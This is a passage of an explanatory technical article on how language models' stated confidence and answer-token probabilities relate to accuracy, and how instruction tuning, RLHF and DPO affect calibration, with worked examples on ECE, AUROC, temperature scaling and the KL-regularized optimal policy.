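# Stated confidence and token probabilities in language models after RLHF

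## Two ways to read a model's confidence

Large language models sometimes answer factual questions incorrectly, so anyone who relies on an answer would like to know how sure the model is of it. There are two common ways to find out. A researcher can look at the probabilities the model computes while it produces the answer, which give an answer-token probability. Or the researcher can ask the model how sure it is and take the figure or phrase it writes back, which is a stated confidence (many papers write "verbalized confidence").

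A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can disagree, and they tend to do so after RLHF. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's answer-token probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after this training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that stated confidence often matched accuracy better than token probabilities did. Interpreting these findings requires knowing where each number comes from.

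### From next-token prediction to RLHF

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A token *k* with logit *x*ₖ gets the probability

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

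where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as training left them; a lower value sharpens them and a higher value flattens them. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, follow the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*: the first draw may give "David", and the next run, on the lengthened text, may give "Fincher".

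A base model is trained only to put more probability on whichever token came next in a vast quantity of internet text. It learns many facts because they help with this task, but the objective is to match the frequencies in the text. A tuned model is trained further on examples of instructions and good replies (instruction tuning), on human preferences, or on both.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the standard outline of preference training. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, the team hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good replies and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those demonstrations. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the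 rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one reply to the other, so a reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score.

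Left to itself, the last step could push the model towards odd outputs that happen to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty. For a reply *y* to a prompt *x*, the model in training earns

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ]

where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference model is the one that the demonstrations produced, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was in the reference model costs about 2.3β.

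A base model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies of text. Tian and colleagues point out that RLHF instead encourages a model to concentrate probability on the answers people prefer. This favors true answers only to the extent that the contractors noticed and rewarded truth, and Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training.

### One question, five readings

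Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answering the *Fight Club* question gives "David" a probability of 0.80 and then "Fincher" 0.95. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer-token probability of "David Fincher" is 0.76. Read literally, this is the probability that these tokens come next. Treating it as the probability that Fincher directed the film is a further step.

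One obstacle to that step is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. The model might have written "Fincher" or "It was David Fincher", and the probability is divided among these wordings. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and puts 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". Someone who looked only at the strings would think the model was split between two answers, but the probability on the meaning *Paris* is 0.9. To account for this, they group outputs that imply each other in the context of the question and add up the probabilities within each group.

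The shares also change when the prompt is reworded. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives an example in which one prompt yields 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", and a reworded prompt with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning is still 0.60. Dixon chose the numbers to keep the total constant, and in a real model it might change too. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem if the model sees lettered options and answers with a letter, because each answer is then a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, considered this format crucial because without it, probability would be split between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first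 US president".

Many companies do not let outsiders see token probabilities, but outsiders can estimate them by asking the model the same question repeatedly. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 runs, the estimated probability of that answer is 0.95. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question, used another language model to decide which answers were equivalent, and took the share of the most common one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same procedure and calls the result semantic confidence. It measures how often the model gives an answer with a certain meaning, which is closer to what one wants to know than the probability of a particular string.

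Sampling also has a weakness, because the result depends on the settings. Under top-p sampling, a common method, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold *p*. With *p* at 0.7, a first token with a probability of 0.75 would come up every time, and the model would look certain. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1 and *p* = 1 for this reason. Tian and colleagues kept each closed model's default settings, which for the Claude models meant *p* = 0.7, so their sampled figures for Claude may overstate how concentrated the underlying probabilities were.

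To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of the token for "True". This is still a token probability, but the token is now a judgement on a proposition, here that David Fincher is the correct answer. A model can therefore produce an answer often and still give it a low P(True). Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples.

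The lettered options also matter because, if the model may reply freely, the probability is split again among words like "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding their probabilities together does not fully solve the problem. Keeling and Street ask how to interpret a model that puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably". "Probably" already expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious rule for combining that degree with the probability of the word.

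To get a stated percentage, the prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Suppose the model writes "David Fincher" and "0.9". This figure is about the same proposition as P(True), but it is sampled as text, while P(True) is read from the output layer. The model may have put a probability of only 0.5 on writing "0.9" and 0.3 on writing "0.8", so a second run can give a different figure. Dixon adds that a printed probability may reflect habits of rounding or of following instructions.

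When a model states its confidence in words, it chooses from a list of phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and researchers convert its choice into a number. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions. One used a survey in which 123 people on social media said what such phrases meant to them. The other gave each phrase a value equal to the share of answers with that phrase that were correct on other questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven phrases evenly from 0 to 1, so "high" counts as 0.83. How well calibrated a phrase appears therefore depends partly on the conversion. If its value is fitted to past accuracy, a model can appear well calibrated by using "likely" consistently, even if readers understand the word differently.

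### Measuring whether confidence fits the facts

Whichever reading one takes, the usual test is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. To reduce this to one number, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

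ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* the number of all answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, each bin holds half of the answers, and the ECE is 0.10.

Papers calculate ECE differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and score the model's confidence in all four options of a question. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each bin and, for multiple choice, score only the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, though comparisons within a paper avoid this problem.

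ECE also doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The model in the example is right on 130 of 200 questions, or 65%. Another model with the same accuracy could assign 0.65 confidence to every answer and have an ECE of 0, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%.

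The constant reporter lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The table compares the two models with a third, equally accurate one whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

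| Model (each right on 65% of 200 questions) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.9 (70% right), half at 0.6 (60% right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| All at 0.65 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| Half at 0.95 (95% right), half at 0.35 (35% right) | 0 | 0.138 | 0.83 |

The constant reporter does better than the first model even on the Brier score, because the first model discriminates only slightly and its overconfidence adds a large penalty. The constant reporter and the third model have the same ECE.

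Miscalibration is often the easier fault to fix. Guo and colleagues found that fitting a single number is often enough. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a value *T*, chosen on separate data, which flattens or sharpens every set of probabilities by the same rule. One can apply it to a stated confidence by treating that confidence as the probability of "right" in a choice between "right" and "wrong". With *T* = 2, the first model's 0.9 becomes 0.75 and its 0.6 becomes 0.55. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.05, while the AUROC stays at 0.55 because the order of the answers has not changed. Temperature scaling can't make the constant reporter informative, since every answer would still get the same confidence.

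### Belief and reward

All of these measures are defined without reference to belief. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street think that researchers who speak of a model's confidence mean a credence in the sense of a real internal state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what the agent does. Keeling and Street consider it unsettled whether language models have such states.

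An action value is the expected reward for producing a given output, while a credence is the probability assigned to a claim being true. The two can differ widely. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right may still have the highest expected reward, and a polite refusal can have a high action value even though it is neither true nor false.

When a model's stated confidence and its answer-token probabilities differ after RLHF, it is unclear whether either shows what the model believes. Because RLHF trains a model on reward, the probabilities may have become something like action values. Some go further and infer that the stated confidence, where it is better calibrated, must be the model's credence. Ouyang and colleagues were more cautious about their own models. They wrote that they could not infer a model's beliefs, and instead measured whether its statements were true.

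## How preference training changed answer-token probabilities

Since 2022, several groups have compared the answer-token probabilities of base models with those of their tuned versions. Most found that tuned models assign their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy warrants, even where accuracy stayed level or rose. The groups disagree about which part of the training is responsible. Few tested whether tuning made the probabilities less informative about which answers are right.

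### The first measurements

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models, calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt contained worked examples. The largest models were also well calibrated on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and on LogiQA, a test that is difficult for language models. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a base model could do badly on a task and still give probabilities that matched how often it was right.

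The base models' accuracy and calibration both fell significantly when the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and adding examples to the prompt did not fix this. So the models had been well calibrated at dividing probability among concrete candidates, which is easier than judging each candidate independently.

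In a short RLHF experiment in the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues tested models that Anthropic had trained from these base models to be helpful and harmless. The models' probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on all three evaluations. This correction is large enough to lower a probability of 0.99 to 0.86, and one of 0.90 to 0.71, on a question with two options. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

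OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. Using a subset of MMLU, OpenAI plotted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D against the share of options that were correct. It described the pre-trained model as highly calibrated and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The drop in calibration was not due to lost knowledge, since the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the professional and academic exams elsewhere in the report.

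The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret further because OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI does report that post-training included RLHF, extra supervised examples on safety, and additional rewards from GPT-4-based classifiers that checked whether the model refused the right requests. But the calibration plots compare only the model before and after all of post-training, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning, imitation of good replies or something else made calibration worse.

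The size of the error also differed greatly between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions with an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time. This compares two generations of model, not one model before and after tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

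### Which stage of training does the harm

Researchers outside the large companies could look more closely once Meta had released the weights of its Llama models. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with tuned versions. They used Vicuna, which its makers had instruction-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, for the first generation of Llama, and Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with both instruction tuning and RLHF, for the second. They converted seven tasks, from commonsense reasoning to detecting toxic comments, into questions with lettered options. Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. In the larger models, the difference in accuracy between base and tuned versions shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration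 remained. Tian and colleagues saw the same tendency when they compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version.

He and colleagues also dealt with a complication that can distort such comparisons. Without examples in the prompt, a base model often doesn't begin its reply with a letter at all, so all four letters get low probabilities. They separate the two things by writing the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as

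*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *F*) × *p*(*F* | *x*)

where *F* is the format of the reply, here one that starts with a letter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model starts with a letter 40% of the time and, when it does, chooses B 75% of the time. The measured probability of B is then 0.30, and the model looks underconfident although it clearly favors B. Five worked examples in the prompt bring the second factor close to 1 and largely leave the first alone, and in this condition He and colleagues found the base models well calibrated.

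Tuned models usually begin with the answer letter even without examples. They were overconfident either way, and the examples only marginally affected their calibration. The change from tuning is therefore in how the model divides its probability among the answers. A comparison without examples may make the base model look worse than it is, and so understate the effect of tuning.

He and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models at successive points in their training. Confidence on MMLU rose at every stage, both when the models learned to imitate good replies and when they learned from preferences, whether or not accuracy improved. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained models themselves and reached a different conclusion about which stage was to blame. They instruction-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA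 model on one of two datasets: Alpaca, which contains instructions and replies that an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks, or OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. They used the same number of examples from each to keep the comparison fair.

Zhu and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, but calibration generally got worse, most of all when they fine-tuned all the model's weights on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm. After one pass through that dataset, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes quickly worsened its calibration. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca does more damage because its examples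 are so similar, though they say this is mostly intuition.

The harm was also smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. With LoRA, further passes through the data often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. Zhu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, and the ECE did not rise significantly, even after three passes. They concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

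This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, and LoRA had protected calibration in their earlier runs. They also began from the dataset that had done the most damage, so some of the possible harm had already happened. The rankings used to train their reward model came from GPT-4 rather than people. A company that trains all of a model's weights for longer, against a reward model built from many human judgements, might get a different result.

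More recent work attributes more of the miscalibration to the preference stage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant overconfidence in a Llama 3.1 model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given replies, produces well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning produce overconfidence. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning raised the average AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.806 to 0.879.

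That seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who attributed the miscalibration to imitation training. The difference may be in what the model imitated. Imitation training rewards probabilities that match the training data, so it should help calibration on questions that resemble those data, but not necessarily on exam questions when the data are a narrow set of machine-written replies, repeated several times. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why some papers report that supervised fine-tuning causes miscalibration and others report that it cures it.

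The choice of measure adds to the disagreement. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) found that the effect of tuning varied with the model, the task and the method of calculating calibration error. The error rose for all models on all tasks only under the strictest analysis, which reduced redundancy among the answer choices and accounted for the confidence in every option.

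### Recent models

Developers have changed their training methods since the models of 2022 and 2023, but the general description of how training affects calibration has hardly changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) still summarizes the field as finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

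In a recent study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of open models on MMLU, each pair consisting of a base model and its tuned version. They ran each tuned model both with the plain prompt given to its base model and with the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so their results combined the effects of the training and the layout.

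| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
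| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

In every pair, the tuned model answered more questions correctly but was worse calibrated. On average, the ECE rose by 0.13 with the plain prompt and by a further 0.03 with the template, so most of the change comes from the training. The increase varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's error roughly doubled, while Gemma 3 4B's grew almost sevenfold, and in each family the smaller tuned model was worse calibrated than the larger one. We can't tell from the table which training stage was responsible, because it covers instruction tuning and preference training together and the three companies trained their models differently.

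These figures probably describe each model's confidence in its chosen answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored its confidence in all four options. Gemma 3 4B with the template was right 58% of the time. If it had put all its probability on one option in every question, scoring all four options would give an ECE of about 0.21, because the gap on the chosen options gets only a quarter of the weight. Scoring only the chosen answer would give 0.42, the difference between a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.58, and the table reports 0.42. The model's reported Brier score, 0.416, also fits scoring the chosen answer alone. This should not affect the comparison between base and tuned models, provided that the researchers scored all the rows in the same way.

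The probabilities of answer letters in a multiple-choice test are a narrow measure of confidence, because people mostly ask models open questions. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple therefore sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and measured semantic confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. They compared this share with accuracy for models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, asking each model to answer in a single word, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any of the three styles. Because the method groups answers by meaning, a tuned model's tendency to use certain phrasings can't explain the result.

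Base models are trained only to predict tokens, so their calibration over meanings needs explaining, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that whenever a base model puts 70% on its most likely answer, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict text better by moving some probability away from that answer, in all its wordings, on every such question. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind is available. They then assume that training on vast amounts of text makes every improvement the network could easily learn. This one is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

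This last condition can be tested. A model that works out its answer step by step often can't predict at the start where it will end up, so its calibration should suffer. The researchers found that base models did lose their reliable calibration when they wrote out their reasoning first. The full argument is unproven, since its later steps rest on the assumption and on proofs of weaker claims, but it offers a simple explanation for the contrast between base and tuned models. Preference training no longer rewards a model for matching the frequencies of text, which removes the pressure that kept its probabilities calibrated. The theory does not imply that tuned models will be overconfident, which would require a further argument about how reward changes probabilities.

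### What a temperature repair implies

These measurements don't show that tuning destroys a model's knowledge of what it doesn't know. Most of them are calibration errors, which don't measure discrimination.

Temperature scaling, the repair used by Kadavath and colleagues, leaves accuracy unchanged and hardly alters how questions rank by the model's confidence in its answers (some may change places when there are more than two options), so it can add almost no information about correctness. If the scaled probabilities are calibrated and vary between questions, the tuned model's logits must already have contained that information.

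Suppose a tuned model answers two-option questions, giving half its answers a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.90. If 86% of the first half and 71% of the second half are right, its ECE is a poor 0.16. A temperature of 2.5 changes the probabilities to 0.86 and 0.71, which nearly eliminates the error. But a model that gives every answer 0.99 and is right 78% of the time would also reach an ECE of zero, at a temperature of about 3.6. A low ECE after temperature scaling therefore doesn't show that the model's probabilities still distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

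In Anthropic's case, a single temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration on three evaluations, which suggests that the base model's confidence information survived RLHF. A model that was equally sure of everything would need a different temperature for each test on which its accuracy differed. Kadavath and colleagues also point to earlier measurements of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored very similarly to a base model run at a lower temperature. Because RLHF also changes what a model answers, it can't have simply multiplied every logit by 2.5, a change that dividing by 2.5 would reverse exactly. On those three evaluations, however, its effect was apparently close to a uniform scaling of the logits.

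*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a fitted temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude, which would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.80. The raw probabilities were again far too concentrated, but by a different amount than in Anthropic's models, so no standard correction applies to every tuned model. Anyone who wants to use these probabilities has to fit the temperature on questions with known answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) notes that such data typically come from the same distribution as the training set, and a temperature fitted to one kind of question may not suit another.

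Very large calibration errors also don't show whether tuning removed the information about which answers are more likely to be right or only compressed it. If Gemma 3 4B is nearly certain of almost every answer, its probabilities may still differ in later decimal places. An ECE with ten bins puts 0.99 and 0.9999 into the same bin, so it barely separates them, but on a two-option question a temperature of 2.5 would turn them into 0.86 and 0.98. If the answers at 0.9999 are right more often than those at 0.99, the information is still there, and otherwise it is gone. The figures of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't show which is the case. The Brier score doesn't either, because overconfidence alone can cause a rise like the one they found, from an average of 0.15 in the base models to 0.23 in the tuned models with the template.

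Settling this would require comparing the AUROC of a base model with that of its tuned version on the same questions, ideally at several points during training. Kadavath and colleagues did not do this in their short experiment, so they could have missed a partial loss. There is also reason to expect that repair sometimes fails. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* argues that models fine-tuned further for better performance enter a "non-calibratable regime", and for these it adds a penalty on calibration error to the training. This resembles the warning that Kadavath and colleagues gave about more intensive reinforcement learning. Their successful repair is good evidence about the models they tested, but a model with much heavier training would have to be measured separately.

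## Whether tuned answer probabilities behave like action values

If RLHF has turned answer-token probabilities into action values, a probability of 0.99 on an answer that is right 60% of the time isn't a mistaken estimate, because it reflects the value of giving that answer rather than the chance that it is true. The mathematics of RLHF only partly supports this view, since in theory a tuned probability combines the reward for an answer with the probability that the reference model already gave it.

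### The best policy under a penalty

Take one question with a fixed set of possible answers. On average, the model's reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model is

*J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [ π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ]

where both sums run over the answers *y*. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the reference. Adding a little probability to an answer changes *J* at the rate *r*(*y*) − β log [ π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ] − β. At the best policy this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could earn more by moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

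π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp( *r*(*y*) / β ) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the same result and notes that the maximum is unique. In logarithms, it reads

log π*(*y*) = log π_ref(*y*) + *r*(*y*) / β − log *Z*

The action value of an answer is its expected reward, *r*(*y*). The tuned log-probability includes both this value divided by β and the reference model's log-probability. If two answers earn the same reward, their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model, however large the reward is. Action values alone determine the tuned probabilities only if the reference model gave every answer the same probability.

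As β gets smaller, the reward term dominates more, until almost all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the reference model, and the form and strength of the penalty together define the target distribution for training, and that a weak penalty tends to concentrate it.

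### A reward that knows the odds

Suppose a model faces 100 questions that it can't tell apart, each with the same two possible answers. The first answer is right on 60 of them and the second on the other 40. The reward depends only on truth, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. Suppose also that the reference model is perfectly calibrated, giving the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

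With β at 0.1, the formula weights the first answer by 0.6 × *e*⁶, or about 242, and the second by 0.4 × *e*⁴, or about 22. The tuned probability of the first answer is therefore about 0.92, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. The output is overconfident even though the reference model and the reward both matched the true odds.

The model has become overconfident because this makes it more accurate. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, it is right 52% of the time. Giving the first answer 92% of the time raises its accuracy to 58%. Always giving the first answer would raise it to 60%, and only the penalty stops the model from doing so.

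The right odds can still be recovered from the tuned model. The log-odds of the first answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) rose from 0.405 in the reference model to 2.405 after tuning. Multiplying this increase of 2 by β gives 0.2, the difference between the two rewards. When the reward is for being right, an answer's action value is its chance of being right. The two chances sum to 1 and differ by 0.2, so they are 0.6 and 0.4. The tuned probability is misleading because the formula divides the action value by a small β, exponentiates the result and multiplies it by the reference probability.

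Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by *T*, restores 0.6 in this example at a temperature of 2.405 / 0.405, or about 5.9. For a question whose answers have chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of being right, the required temperature is about 4.6. The table repeats both calculations for other values of β, again with a calibrated reference model and a reward equal to the chance of being right.

| β | Tuned probability, 0.6/0.4 question | Temperature that restores 0.6 | Tuned probability, 0.9/0.1 question | Temperature that restores 0.9 |
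|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.745 | 2.6 | 0.992 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 5.9 | 0.99996 | 4.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.999 | 17.4 | above 0.999999 | 13.1 |

No single temperature corrects the probabilities for both questions exactly, but one can come close. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 4.6 restores the probability of 0.9 and brings the other to 0.63 instead of 0.60. On a test with equal numbers of each question, this leaves an ECE of about 0.013. The success of a single temperature in Anthropic's RLHF models is therefore compatible with the action-value reading.

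A single temperature recovers the reference probabilities exactly if the reward increases linearly with the reference model's log-probability, so that *r*(*y*) = *a* log π_ref(*y*) + *c*. The formula then raises every reference probability to the power 1 + *a*/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 + *a*/β undoes this on every question. For example, if *a* is 0.15 and β is 0.1, the temperature is 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used.

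Such a reward could arise from RLHF because reward models learn from comparisons. Suppose that the contractors know the right answers but the reward model can't tell the 100 questions apart. In its training data, the first answer wins 60 comparisons and loses 40. Since the difference between two scores represents the log-odds of winning, the model learns a difference of log(0.6/0.4). This is the special case with *a* = 1, and at β = 0.1 a temperature of 11 repairs the probabilities on every question. Whether one temperature is enough therefore depends on how the reward rises with the chance of being right, which differs between a reward for correctness and a reward learned from comparisons.

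### One token at a time

The derivation treats an answer as a single choice, but a model chooses one token after another. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out the version for tokens. They treat the text so far as a state *s* and the next token as an action *a*. *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward if the model writes that token and continues in the best way. The best policy is then

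π*(*a* | *s*) = exp( [ *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*) ] / β )

where *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the text before the choice. A model's logits can therefore be read as *Q*-values, which sounds like a pure action-value reading. But these *Q*-values include the penalty. For any token but the last,

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β log π_ref(*a* | *s*) + *V*\*(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the text with the new token added. The reference model's log-probability is part of the value, just as it was for whole answers. To isolate the effect of the reward, one has to look at the change from the reference model: β log [ π*(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*) ] equals *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*\*(*s*′) − *V*\*(*s*), or how much the token improves the model's prospects.

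The value of a token also depends on all the replies it could lead to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference model gives two opening words equal probability. One always leads to an answer with a reward of 0.6. The other leads half the time to a reply worth 0.9 and half the time to one worth 0.3. The average reward is the same, but at β = 0.1 the tuned model chooses the second opening about ten times as often, because tuning also makes the better reply more likely to follow it. The probability of a first word may therefore be a poor guide to whether any particular answer is true. A multiple-choice test largely avoids this problem, since the reply can end with the letter.

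Rafailov and colleagues tested these ideas on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, someone asks whether to negotiate an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary to describe an offer of 250,000 for a management position. The log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's changed mainly at the false words. They also searched for summaries to which the tuned model gave high probability, keeping five candidates at each step. This raised the model's win rate against summaries people had preferred, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%, but wider searches produced much longer and worse summaries.

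Both results suggest that tuned probabilities contain information about value. The first is a qualitative observation from a few examples, and it concerns the change in probability from the reference model, not the tuned probability itself.

The theory alone is not evidence that RLHF turned probabilities into action values, because Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is the best policy for some reward, including base models never trained on one. The action-value reading can be tested only if someone specifies the reward independently. The problem is greater for DPO, which defines its reward as the log-ratio to the reference model, so the two agree by definition. A researcher therefore has to compare the log-ratio with something outside the training, such as new human judgements or the truth.

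### Guessing and estimating

Wagner and Abend (2026) reach a similar view without relying on the formula in their position paper, *Express Your Doubts*. They distinguish distribution estimation, or matching the frequencies of outcomes, from response prediction, or giving the best single output. Their example is a coin biased toward heads. If it lands heads 60% of the time, someone estimating the distribution should put 0.6 on heads, while someone guessing each toss should say "heads" every time.

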